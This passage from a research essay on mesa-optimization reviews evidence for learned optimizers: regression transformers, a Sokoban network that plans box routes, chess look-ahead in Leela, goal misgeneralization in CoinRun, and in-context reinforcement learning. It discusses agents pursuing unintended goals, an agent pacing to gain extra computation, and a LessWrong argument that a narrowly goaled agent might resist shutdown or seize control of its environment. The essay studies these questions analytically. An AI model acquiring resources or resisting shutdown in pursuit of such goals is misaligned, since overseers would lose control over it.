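In simpler networks, the threshold is far lower. *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (2024) describes an exactly solvable model in which memorizing gives way to the general method once there are more rules than input dimensions. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that this transition persists when the training rules are not spread evenly in all directions. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), which used ten dimensions, the error on new problems rose during training on 10 rules and fell steadily during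 training on 100. *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2023) proves that a single linear attention layer needs only a small number of rules to come close to the best possible ridge regression. These models probably need so few because they have little room to memorize. The number of tasks at which a general method appears therefore varies between models.

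Training on a wider variety of rules may also make a model less accurate on familiar ones, depending on how it learns. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) compares a model that learns its own features of the input with one whose features are fixed. Training on more rules improved both models on new rules, but only the model with fixed features lost much accuracy on the old ones.

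### Both outcomes are ways of fitting data

Training a network on more rules can lead it to learn a general fitting rule, but doesn't give it goals about the world. The network never has actions to compare, whether it trains on 64 rules or 32,768. A commenter on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* wrote that Hubinger and colleagues barely discussed supervised learning, where a network learns from correct answers, and that a predictor trained on diverse enough data might also become an optimizer. These experiments support the second point only for optimizers that fit data.

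It isn't clear that the general method involves more search than memorizing does. Written as a formula, the memorizing predictor scores every candidate in a list, much like a textbook search. Ridge regression can be computed directly, for example with Gauss-Jordan elimination, a standard way to solve linear equations. *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* reserves the word "search" for methods that evaluate many candidates, and describes applying it to Gauss-Jordan elimination as strange.

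Trained networks may not memorize in the way the formula suggests, though. Gibson and colleagues traced how their Markov chain networks memorized. The network averages information about neighboring symbols into a summary of the sequence, and a later layer uses the summary to retrieve stored probabilities. When the researchers replaced the summary of one sequence with that of another, the network predicted according to the second sequence's chain. This is closer to recognizing a familiar problem than to searching for an answer. The general method in these networks is hardly a search either, since it looks up earlier occurrences of the current symbol and counts what came next. The Markov chain results therefore show when a network learns something that works on new problems, but not when it becomes an optimizer.

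### One narrow task with endless instances

Linear regression with eight inputs can be described as one narrow task or as an unlimited number of tasks, since there are infinitely many possible rules and each needs its own weights. Whether the 2019 model predicts an optimizer depends on which description we use to count *N*. Hubinger and colleagues concede in a footnote that their definition of *N* is "somewhat vague", because an environment can be divided into instances at several levels. For example, one environment might always have the same general layout but random details, while another might have two very different layouts with little variation inside each. They don't say which has the larger *N*, and suggest varying one level while holding the others constant.

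Researchers can do this with regression because they generate the data themselves, but it is much harder with a real service. Although a translation system has a single job, nearly every text it receives is new, so limiting a system to translation does not reduce the variety of texts. Raventós and colleagues note that it is unclear how to sort a large body of text into tasks, let alone measure how diverse those tasks are.

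Developers could also restrict the instances by training on only a few texts. The regression results suggest that the resulting system would do very well on what it has seen and poorly on anything else. Most services are useful because they handle new cases, and the variety that teaches them to do so also favors a general method. Task restriction is therefore least practical for services that must handle the most varied inputs, even if their job can be described in one sentence.

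Variety depends on how different the training rules are as well as how many there are. A model may learn less from a thousand nearly identical rules than from a hundred very different ones. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) separated these two factors in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*. Each rule was a direction in a ten-dimensional space, and they drew the training rules only from directions within a certain angle of a fixed one. At 15° the rules were all similar, and at 180° they covered every direction.

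Networks trained within less than about 120° solved new problems from that range but failed outside it. Above 120°, they did about equally well in every direction, including directions almost opposite to the center of the training range. With noisy outputs, the change came at about 135°. The angle stayed much the same in networks with 2, 3 or 10 layers and in spaces with as few as three dimensions. By contrast, the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found rose with the number of dimensions.

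An angle of 120° includes most directions, three quarters of them in three dimensions and about 94% in ten. Still, the networks used rules outside that angle, which the best possible predictor for the training range would never do.

Goddard and colleagues then trained 480 networks, varying both the angle and the number of rules, which ranged from 4 to 2,048. Some networks only memorized, some handled new rules within the training range, and others handled rules from anywhere. The boundaries between these outcomes depended on both the angle and the number of rules, so a service trained on very many similar cases could acquire a fitting method that works only on cases of that kind. This is the most encouraging result here for task restriction, but it concerns how far a method generalizes, and networks that handle new rules only within the training range have still learned a way of fitting new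 data.

### A search learned from a single maze

Hubinger and colleagues also describe a case in which restricting the number of training instances might not help at all. A network is trained to output a path through a single maze. Because its tuning doesn't have to be spread across many mazes, the argument from diversity gives little reason to expect it to learn a search. But if the path has 10,000 left-or-right turns, listing them takes 10,000 bits, and a general pathfinding program might be shorter. A training procedure that strongly favored short programs could therefore produce a network that solves any maze, although it had seen only one.

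The efficiency objection in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* also applies here. The objection is that training doesn't strongly favor short programs, and a search uses up the network's limited computation. Human programmers do favor short programs, because their own time is scarce and computer time is plentiful. Hubinger and colleagues partly agree, since they expect a penalty on long programs to favor learned optimizers and a penalty on running time to work against them.

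The evidence from the regression experiments is mixed. Wurgaft and colleagues could not reproduce their networks' behavior without assuming a preference for simpler methods, so training does seem to favor such methods somewhat, as the maze example requires. But the networks that Carroll and colleagues trained on only a few rules went straight to memorizing them. This doesn't refute the maze example, because a rule with eight weights is probably shorter than any program for fitting rules. A fair test would need a single problem with a long solution that a short general method could find.

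Regression also provides little evidence about the objection based on computation, because a step of fitting takes a single attention layer, whereas a search through a maze may have to follow many branches before it finds the exit. The objection includes an exception for agents in randomized mazes. Every maze is new and offers few regularities to exploit, so direct responses have little or no computational advantage, and a preference for simplicity could be enough to produce an internal search.

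## Game-playing networks that search over future positions

The clearest examples of learned planning come from games in which almost every level is new. Even critics of the idea that networks search internally make an exception for randomized mazes, which share this feature. The best-studied planner is a small network that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. It searches over routes for the boxes and favors those that end at a target. A much larger chess network also computes future moves before it chooses the next one, although it is less clear that it compares alternatives. Both networks are closer to the optimizers that worried Hubinger and colleagues than any network that fits regressions in context is, but they act only on a game board.

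### Learning Sokoban without a built-in planner

A Sokoban player must push four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) used reinforcement learning to train networks on this game, rewarding them for getting boxes onto targets and finishing levels. The training was model-free, meaning that the researchers gave the networks neither a simulation of the game nor a search procedure.

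Their network, called DRC, has a memory with the same layout as the board. Each square has its own set of numbers, which the network updates by combining them with the numbers on neighboring squares. The main version has three layers and runs through them three times before each move, with each run called a tick. The memory carries over between moves, so the network can continue an earlier calculation.

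After a billion training steps, the network solved 99% of new levels of ordinary difficulty. A large network without such a memory solved 96%, and a system built to simulate future moves solved 84%.

Guez and colleagues defined planning by behavior, saying that a planner should handle new situations, learn from limited data and benefit from extra computation time. The network did all three. For example, it was trained on levels with four boxes, but its performance fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven. Giving it up to ten extra steps of computation before its first move raised its success on harder levels by about 5%.

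They also varied the number of training levels. With 10,000 levels, the main network's success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on training levels, and a smaller version's was 33.5 points lower. In the regression experiments, by contrast, larger networks needed more variety before they stopped memorizing. One possible reason is that solving Sokoban takes up much more of a network's capacity than fitting a line, so the smaller network had no room for a good method.

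None of this shows what happens inside the network, since a large collection of rules of thumb might also do well on new levels.

### Reading the plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, set a stricter standard, under which an agent plans only if it forms plans, evaluates them by their predicted consequences and acts on them. They trained their own DRC network and used linear probes to look for two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each answer was one of the four directions or "never". The probes did far better on the network's memory than on the board itself, so the network had already computed most of this information.

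When the researchers drew the probes' outputs as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew over successive ticks, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, with several growing at once. Sometimes the arrows first followed an obvious route that didn't work, then shifted to a longer one that did. In other levels, the network changed which box it would push to which target. It also formed plans in levels from which the researchers had removed the agent.

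*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) measured how far ahead the network's plan reaches. A probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. Half of the ordinary training levels take no more than 30 steps to solve, so the plan can cover a whole level.

### Changing the plan

To check that the agent uses the plan, both groups edited it and watched whether the agent's behavior changed. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the pattern for "never" to the memory of squares on the short route, and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. Half of the levels tested the agent's own route, and the other half tested the route of a box. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route after these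 edits and after edits that used random patterns.

| Layer edited | Agent's route | Random patterns | Box's route | Random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

In a harder test on standard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues tried to change the direction of individual pushes. On average, 49.3% of these edits worked. Many of the others would have trapped a box, for example against a wall that it later had to leave. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a case as a success if any worked without obviously trapping the box, the success rate rose to 82.5%. Edits to the agent's own path worked only 7.1% of the time, which suggests that the plan is mainly about the boxes.

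After the researchers imposed a worse plan and stopped editing, the network usually formed a better one and followed it. This is good evidence that the network keeps computing its plan rather than replaying a stored list of moves.

### How routes compete

A network can form a plan without searching. The 2024 study defined search as producing several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the best. It found no sign that the network holds several plans at once or assigns a value to each, and concluded with low confidence that the network does not search.

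*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later study from largely the same group, found competing routes by examining the weights directly. It reports that 59 of the 96 numbers the network stores for each square hold parts of planned routes. Most of them stand for a single direction. For example, a high value for "right" on a square means that a box there will go right. When the researchers erased what these 59 numbers carried over from the previous step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%.

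The network starts routes at boxes and targets, and a set of weights extends each route by copying its activity to the next square in the same direction. Weaker weights turn corners, so routes run straight where they can. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, and the same weights carry these back along the route and erase it. If two routes leave a square in different directions, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains. On a level with two equally good routes, one suppressed the other, but both stayed active when the researchers removed the connections responsible for the suppression.

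The network therefore produces candidate routes, rejects those that fail and selects among the rest. The weights that extend routes also form part of a model of the game, since they encode where a push will move a box. The 2025 study concludes that "agentic mesa-optimizers" exist and contrasts them with the regression transformers, which it describes as not showing agentic behavior. The researchers analyzed only one network in detail, but they found the main mechanisms in four others.

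Someone who reads the 2019 definition strictly could still object that no part of the network computes a separate objective function. The score is spread over the strength of the routes and how they grow. The network also has built-in biases toward some directions, which partly supports the prediction that networks rely on messy heuristics rather than clean search.

The internal score also differs from the reward. Each step lowers the reward by 0.1, but the strength of a route does not depend on its length. Short routes usually win because the network completes them first. Suppose, for simplicity, that a route grows by one square from each end per tick. A route of six squares takes three ticks to complete and a route of ten takes five, so the short route can suppress the long one before the long one is complete. The researchers used this to make the network take the longer of two routes.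 This is a gap between the base objective and the internal one, like the gap in the red door example, but it only makes the agent take a few extra steps.

### Buying time to think

In the 2024 study, six extra steps of computation before the first move raised the share of medium-difficulty levels solved by 4.7%, but the share fell slightly beyond about 16 extra steps. Levels with long solutions benefited most. Without extra time, the network pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early on the levels that it solved only with extra time. During the extra steps, its plan became longer and more accurate. Bush and colleagues saw the same improvement in plans over 15 extra ticks, and found that the benefit from extra time appeared in training along with the ability to represent plans.

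The agent also creates such pauses itself. It sometimes walks in a circle and returns to the same square without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues call this pacing and give several reasons to think it serves to gain computing time. Most of these cycles start within the first five steps. At the start of a cycle, the plan is less accurate than at comparable moments, and it then improves about 60% faster per step. Six forced thinking steps eliminated about three quarters of the early cycles. When the researchers replaced a cycle with a pause of the same length, the agent followed the same path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.

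Pacing is a small example of an instrumental goal, because the agent gives up some reward to get a resource that helps it finish. This partly fits Drexler's claim about bounded tasks, since the agent gains only a few more steps of computation within the same level. But it also shows that an agent can have a reason to acquire resources even in a narrow, short task.

Recurrence probably makes this kind of planning easier to learn. In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026), recurrent Sokoban agents did best with two to four layers, while agents without recurrence benefited from more layers. A four-layer agent started with a more complete plan than a two-layer one, but the two-layer agent caught up over the next few moves. The designers built the loop into these recurrent networks, so training only had to find a useful step to repeat. The objection that gradient descent can't easily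 build loops therefore mostly doesn't apply here.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

The chess network has no such loop. It comes from Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine based on a neural network. The engine normally combines the network with Monte Carlo tree search, but the studies described here concern the network alone, which chooses a move in one forward pass. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights, and it treats each of the 64 squares as a token. Without tree search, it still reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

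Unlike the Sokoban network, it learned to predict which moves the search program had favored in earlier games, so training never scored it on the results of its own moves. A system trained only to imitate can therefore learn to look ahead, if looking ahead helps it predict a planner's moves.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves but a weaker version does not. In one, White moves a knight to a square where a pawn can take it, the pawn takes it, and White's rook then gives checkmate. The rook's move is the third, counting each player's turn as a move. In puzzles like this, a probe predicted the third move's destination from Leela's activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% from those of a network with random weights.

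The researchers then tested whether Leela uses this information. They ran the network on a slightly altered board, where a different move was best, and copied the activations for one square from that run into a run on the original board. When they did this in layer 10 for the square where the third move ends, the log odds of the correct first move fell by 1.88 on average. If the move had a probability of 50%, its odds were 1 to 1. They fall to *e*⁻¹·⁸⁸, or about 0.15 to 1, which is a probability of 13%. Even the most important of the other squares had an average effect of only 0.55, which would lower 50% to 37%. (This leaves out the altered square and the destination of the first move, which matter for obvious reasons.)

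They also found an attention head that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Setting a single number in this head to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Other heads follow how particular pieces move. They blocked these heads from using the third move's square, so that the network could not work out what the piece would do there. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles with more than three moves.

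Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles likely to require look-ahead and tested only one line of play, so their results do not show that Leela compares alternatives. Cruz (2025) extended this work in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, finding traces of the fifth and seventh moves, though the seventh was hard to read and seems close to the limit of Leela's look-ahead. He also examined 609 puzzles with two lines that Leela rated about equally. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the network more likely to start the other, as we would expect if it compares the two, but Cruz could not rule out sophisticated pattern matching. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke the network's computation into simpler parts and also found signs that it considers tactical ideas in parallel.

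### Look-ahead that does not decide the move

Leela's look-ahead can find the right move even when the network plays a different one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which stopping at an intermediate layer gave the right move but the final output was wrong. Look-ahead seemed to work normally in these puzzles, and a probe could still read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that Leela solved.

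Most of these puzzles (87.3%) required a sacrifice, and the network usually chose a quiet move instead. Its last layers increasingly favor safe play, which is sensible in most games. Shifting the activations so that the opponent's threats counted for less led the network to solve 71.7% of the puzzles. On a general set of puzzles, the same change raised the solve rate from 88.6% to 92.4%, although the network failed some puzzles it had previously solved.

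The base objective does not explain these failures. When the researchers ran the search program that produces Leela's training targets, it gave the correct move an average of 93.1% of the weight. Leela also has a separate output that estimates the chance of winning, and in 97% of these puzzles the estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move Leela chose. Leela therefore does not simply pick the move that leads to the position it rates highest. The evidence that Leela is an outcome-directed optimizer is weaker than the evidence for the Sokoban network, and finding a planning mechanism in a network is not enough to predict what the network will do.

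Language models can also search in their written reasoning, outside any single forward pass. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reconstructs the moves that language models considered while playing four-in-a-row. The models searched less deeply than people. Once the researchers accounted for how many alternatives a model considered, the depth of its search did not help predict how well it played. Among people, expertise in the game depends mainly on deeper search.

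### A competent agent with the wrong target

The Sokoban and chess networks pursue roughly what their training rewarded, but some other trained agents do not. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) describes agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was worth 10 points, nothing else earned a reward, and during training the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent often missed it and ran skillfully to the right end. This is called goal misgeneralization, in which an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues something other than what its designers intended.

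The more often the researchers placed the coin at random during training, the less often the agent ignored it. Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that an agent trained with coins spread over only the last 20% of the level could find them anywhere.

A few unusual levels may not be enough, because standard training maximizes the average reward. Suppose the coin is somewhere else in one level out of 1,000, and an agent that always runs to the end misses it. This agent averages 9.99 points, while one that goes to the coin averages 10, so training favors the second agent only very weakly. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes minimizing regret, the gap between an agent's reward and the best possible reward, in the situations where it is largest. The first agent's regret in the unusual level is the full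 10 points, so this objective strongly favors the second agent. The paper proves that training for average reward is vulnerable to this failure when such levels are rare enough, and that approximately minimizing the largest expected regret avoids it.

It is still hard to predict which goal an agent will learn. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies this prediction problem in agents from more than 100 training procedures, each tested in more than 250 new environments.

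CoinRun is good evidence that an agent can be competent at the wrong thing, but it does not show that the agent searches. A program with two rules, "run right" and "jump if something is in the way", could also finish the training levels and run past a coin in a new one, without comparing actions or representing a goal. To tell this program apart from an agent that plans a route to the right-hand wall, researchers would have to examine the network, as they did with Sokoban, or design levels where the two behave differently, such as one where the only route to the wall starts to the left.

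The best evidence for internal search and the best-known example of a wrong goal therefore come from different networks. The Sokoban network comes closest to showing both, because it chooses routes without regard to their length.

### Whether a game board counts as the world

The Sokoban network is outcome-directed because it chooses routes by where they lead, but it is less clear whether a game board counts as part of the world.

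The network's algorithm is the same whether or not the board is simulated. This weakens the case against counting the board, which is that Hubinger and colleagues were worried about objectives that extend to the real world, while a Sokoban level is tiny and fully visible, with only four possible actions. If someone connected the same network to a warehouse robot, with a camera that turned the floor into a grid of walls, boxes and targets, the network would compute the same routes and the robot would push real boxes.

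It would also ignore everything that the grid leaves out. If a person on the floor did not appear in the grid, the network could not plan to avoid or deceive them. Safety depends on which states an optimizer's internal model can represent and what its actions can affect. The Sokoban network does plan, but it can represent and affect very little. Its planning extends to larger boards, though these still contain only walls, boxes and targets. In the 2025 study, a 1.4-fold increase in the weights that extend routes let the network solve a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards.

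### Goals that exist only inside the game

One argument for not worrying about such planners is that their goals are defined only within the training environment. An agent whose objective scores only Sokoban boards would have no preferences about the outside world. It would have no use for money or political power, and nothing left to pursue once the level ended.

A reply on LessWrong is that such an agent could still want to restore or control its environment. The game runs on someone's computer, which people can switch off. If the agent preferred a world with solved boards to one without them, it would have a reason to keep the computer running or to take control of the program that generates the levels. A very narrow goal could therefore motivate actions far outside the game.

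The reply depends on what exactly the goal is. Compare two possible scores for a plan:

score A = the number of boxes on targets at the end of this level

score B = the number of levels that the agent will ever solve

Switching off the computer after the level doesn't change score A, but it lowers score B. If the agent's moves during training never affect whether another level follows, solving the current level is the best way to raise either score, so rewards can't distinguish them. The training used for Sokoban favors short-term goals, since each level ends after at most 120 steps and later rewards count for less. In the 2024 study, each further step of delay reduced a reward's weight by 3%, so a reward 100 steps away counted for about 5% of its value. This gives some reason to expect something closer to A, but doesn't guarantee it.

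Even an agent with score B needs an internal model in which the game is part of a larger world that includes a computer and people who might turn it off. It also needs actions that affect that world, and enough foresight to find a plan that uses those actions and scores better than continuing to play. The Sokoban network has none of these. Its model covers the movement of boxes, and its only actions are steps on the grid.

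The argument that goals inside a game are harmless is therefore convincing for these networks, but mostly because of what they cannot represent or do. It is much weaker for a general agent that plays the same game with internet access and knows it is running on a computer. That agent's safety would depend largely on whether training had produced something like score A or something like score B.

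## Networks that learn from rewards in their context

The Sokoban network learned during training how boxes move and what earns a reward. Other networks have to learn which actions earn rewards as they act. Their context holds past actions and the rewards that followed, and their output is the next action. As the context fills up, they choose better actions, although their weights stay fixed. Researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning. It lies between fitting data and steering toward outcomes, because the network has to estimate each action's value and then act on the estimates.

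### A bandit with two arms

The simplest example is the multi-armed bandit, which Demski placed near the border between selection and control. Suppose a player has pulled arm A three times, with rewards of 1, 0 and 1, and arm B twice, with rewards of 0 and 0. The value *a* that best fits the record of arm A minimizes

(1 − *a*)² + (0 − *a*)² + (1 − *a*)²

The answer is the average, 2/3, and the same calculation gives 0 for arm B. This is data fitting because the estimates depend only on the five recorded rewards.

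If the player now pulls A because 2/3 is more than 0, the estimates serve as scores for actions. The candidates are the two arms, and each arm's score is the reward the player expects from pulling it, so this choice is aimed at reward.

The reason to pull B again would be to gather data that could improve later pulls. If the reward rates of new arms are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the best estimates are 3/5 for A and 1/4 for B, and there is still an 11% chance that B is the better arm despite its two failures. Pulling B once more instead of A lowers the expected reward by 0.35. Even if that pull revealed for certain which arm was better, the knowledge would raise the expected reward of each later pull by only about 0.018, so the player would need 20 later pulls to make up the loss. A real pull reveals much less, so B is worth trying only in a much longer game, and pulling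 it is a mistake when only one pull is left.

### Training for reward over several episodes

How much a network explores depends on how far ahead its training counts rewards. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) used this to train a recurrent network that learns new tasks by itself. For each trial, they drew a random environment and let the network play several episodes in it. At every step, the network received the current state, its last action, the last reward and a signal for whether the episode had ended. The researchers cleared its memory between trials but not between episodes. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the weights to increase the total reward over whole trials. As *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, this objective makes it worthwhile to explore early, because the network can use what it learns to earn rewards in later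 episodes.

After training, the weights stayed fixed and only the memory changed. The table shows the average total reward on 1,000 bandits. The greedy method always pulls the arm with the highest estimate. Thompson sampling draws a plausible payout rate for each arm and pulls the arm with the highest draw, so it would pull B 11% of the time in the example above. The Gittins index is the optimal method for endless games in which later rewards count for less.

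| Arms | Pulls | Random | Greedy | Thompson sampling | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 5.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 100 | 49.9 | 74.8 | 74.7 | 78.3 | 78.7 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 402.8 | 427.2 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

The network fell short in the longest game, but the same design matched the Gittins index when the researchers trained it to imitate that method's choices. The design could therefore represent a strategy that good, and the shortfall came from the training.

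In random environments with ten states and five actions, RL² got a higher total reward over 10 episodes than any of the standard methods, with 156.2 against 150.2 for the best of them. Over 100 episodes, the best standard method got more reward than RL², with 1,973.9 against 1,913.7. Duan and colleagues suggest that ten episodes are too few to estimate the whole environment, so stopping exploration early yields more reward, and that their network learned to do so.

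Another test of the method used small 3D mazes, which the network observed only through images. The layout and the target stayed the same across the episodes of a trial. Successful runs took 52.4 steps on average in the first episode and 39.1 in the second, so the network was using information from the first episode. Sometimes it failed to return to a target it had already found and searched again.

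### Imitating a learner

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, produced in-context learning through imitation alone. They ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on many separate tasks and recorded each run's observations, actions and rewards in order, from early failures, when the agent wandered about, to later episodes, when it went straight to its goal. They then trained a transformer to predict the next action in excerpts that spanned several episodes. To predict well, the transformer had to account for how skilled the recorded agent was at that point and how it was improving.

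In a new task, the transformer starts with an empty context and acts like an agent at the start of training. Its actions and their rewards go into the context. Once the context contains some successes, it looks like the record of an agent partway through training, and such a record is likely to continue with slightly better actions. The transformer takes those actions, which improves the record further.

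In one environment, Dark Room, the agent moves around a 9 × 9 grid for 20 steps per episode and sees only its own coordinates. It has to find the one square that gives a reward. In a harder version, the agent has to find an invisible key and then an invisible door, and there are 6,561 possible combinations of key and door positions. The transformer did almost as well as possible on these, though it had trained on fewer than 2,000 of them. It also learned to find a hidden platform in a 3D maze using images, and its final performance was within 13% of RL²'s.

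A transformer trained only on records of experts failed to learn in most of these environments. In-context learning began to appear when the context was about as long as one episode, and near-optimal learning required a context of two to four episodes.

### Whether a simpler rule would do

The LessWrong post *Caution when interpreting DeepMind's in-context RL paper* argues that these results don't require the transformer to have learned a reinforcement learning algorithm. In Dark Room, the tasks differ only in which of 81 squares gives the reward, so a short rule would be enough. The transformer could go to where an earlier episode in the context ended with a reward, and move around more or less at random if none did. The post's author strongly suspects that the transformer learned something close to this, perhaps with a few additions such as trying a different area after a failure.

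The rule would also explain why training on the expert records didn't work. Every expert episode ends in success, so a network trained on them is never trained to respond to a missing reward. It probably picks some square and keeps going there.

This explanation is plausible for Dark Room, but the post doesn't test it. The same explanation may also account for a result that seems to favor Algorithm Distillation. When Laskin and colleagues trained the transformer on every tenth episode of the records, it learned new tasks in fewer steps than the original algorithm. An algorithm that changes weights needs many episodes to learn where the goal is, while the short rule needs only one success.

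The rule covers the other tasks less well. In the task with a key and a door, the agent has to remember two places in the right order. Laskin and colleagues also trained the transformer on bandits with ten arms, where the odd-numbered arms were usually the good ones, and then tested it on bandits where the even-numbered arms usually were. It did nearly as well as the algorithm it had imitated, so it hadn't just memorized which arms tend to be good. But it could still have learned some other simple rule. In the RL² table, the greedy method scores 74.8 in the game with 5 arms and 100 pulls, not far below the best score of 78.7, so high scores alone can't show how sophisticated the learned method is.

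The post says a better test would be to train a transformer on Dark Room and see whether it can learn a substantially different task in context, such as collecting keys and unlocking boxes. Its author would count success as strong evidence of a mesa-optimizer with a fairly general learning algorithm. In the experiments with keys, the transformer had already trained on tasks of the same kind.

### Estimating future reward in a forward pass

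More direct evidence comes from simpler networks whose weights researchers can read. Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, studied how a transformer can estimate the value of a state, meaning the total future reward to expect from it. Temporal-difference learning makes this estimate by comparing successive predictions. If an agent moves from state *s* to state *s*′ and receives the reward *r*, the error in the estimate *v*(*s*) is

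δ = *r* + γ*v*(*s*′) − *v*(*s*)

where γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The method then changes *v*(*s*) in proportion to δ.

Suppose an agent moves from X to Y without a reward, and then from Y to the end with a reward of 10. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9, let the estimated values of X and Y start at 0, and let each update remove the whole error. The first update raises the value of Y to 10 but leaves the value of X at 0, because it still uses the old value of Y. The second raises the value of X to 0.9 × 10 = 9. Each update passes information about the reward back by one state.

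Wang and colleagues proved that each layer of a linear transformer can perform one such update on all the transitions in its context. The example would take two layers. Each token holds a description of a state, a discounted description of the next state, and the reward. The construction resembles the one for regression, and each layer again leaves the remaining error in the last part of the token. But here the target, *r* + γ*v*(*s*′), contains one of the network's own estimates, and changing the estimates therefore changes the targets too. The update ignores this, so it is not true gradient descent.

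The researchers trained a three-layer transformer, with the same weights in each layer, on 4,000 randomly generated tasks. Although they trained it only to estimate values well, its learned matrices closely matched the constructed ones. As in the regression experiments, the network learned a general method only from varied tasks. The method did not appear when the states' descriptions or the chances of moving between states were the same in every task.

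This network still only fits data, because it estimates how well a fixed way of acting will turn out and does not choose actions. *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (Liang and Lai, 2026) describes a single attention layer that takes in recent experience and a set of action values and outputs improved values. A separate program acts on these, usually choosing the action with the highest value, and feeds the new experience back into the layer. After training on 5,000 random environments with nine states and four actions, the layer closely tracked a standard algorithm, SARSA, on 100 new ones. It also found the shortest safe path around a cliff in a task unlike those in training.

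However, Liang and Lai trained the layer to copy SARSA's updates, so it was expected to learn SARSA. Their proof that training leads to the right weights applies only if training starts close to those weights. In *From Weak Data to Strong Policy* (2026), a transformer likewise outputs a value for every action, and the agent adds the result of each action to the context.

A participant in the LessWrong discussion doubted that in-context reinforcement learning would matter much, because a network can learn only from what fits in its context. But the context doesn't have to store raw experience. *Provable Transformer Context Compression for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Mo and colleagues, 2026) calculates how small a context can be and still reproduce a given number of temporal-difference updates exactly. In one experiment, allowing an error of 0.01 made the context 88.7% smaller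 than the statistics the method normally uses.

### Larger systems

In *Vintix II*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with 928 million weights on 209 tasks in ten domains, including driving, robotics and heating control. The network, also called Vintix II, is one of the largest recent systems. It uses a method called the Decision-Pretrained Transformer. The context holds actions and rewards from a task, and the network learns to predict what a skilled agent would do in that task. Unlike Algorithm Distillation, this method doesn't require the network to imitate a slow learner.

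The researchers tested Vintix II on 46 new tasks in the same domains, using a scale where random actions score 0% and the skilled agent scores 100%. With up to 2,500 steps of demonstration in its context, the network scored 102% on driving, 100% on a set of control problems, and 92% and 78% on two sets of building-energy tasks. In eight of the ten domains, it did about as well when it started with an empty context. It did worse in the other two, which involve handling objects with robot arms and hands.

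Much of this performance may come from training rather than learning in context. On the training tasks in four domains, the network performed nearly as well as the skilled agent in its first episode. Polubarov and colleagues acknowledge that its ability to explore remains limited. The network also can't move to a new domain, because each group of tasks has its own input and output layers.

They found that the network's choices became less varied as its context grew, and considered this consistent with posterior sampling, the general form of Thompson sampling. In theory, a Decision-Pretrained Transformer with unlimited data and capacity does exact posterior sampling. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea more strictly on bandits. The order of the rewards makes no difference to a posterior sampler, so 1, 0, 1 from arm A should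 lead to the same choices as 1, 1, 0. Its current chance of choosing an arm should also equal its average later chance, taken over the rewards it predicts. If it now chooses B 11% of the time, that average should also be 11%.

The networks consistently failed the tests, even when their rewards closely tracked those of Thompson sampling. They still failed after being made insensitive to order. Chen and colleagues studied much smaller problems than those in Vintix II, but their result shows that a network can earn rewards similar to a known algorithm's without running that algorithm.

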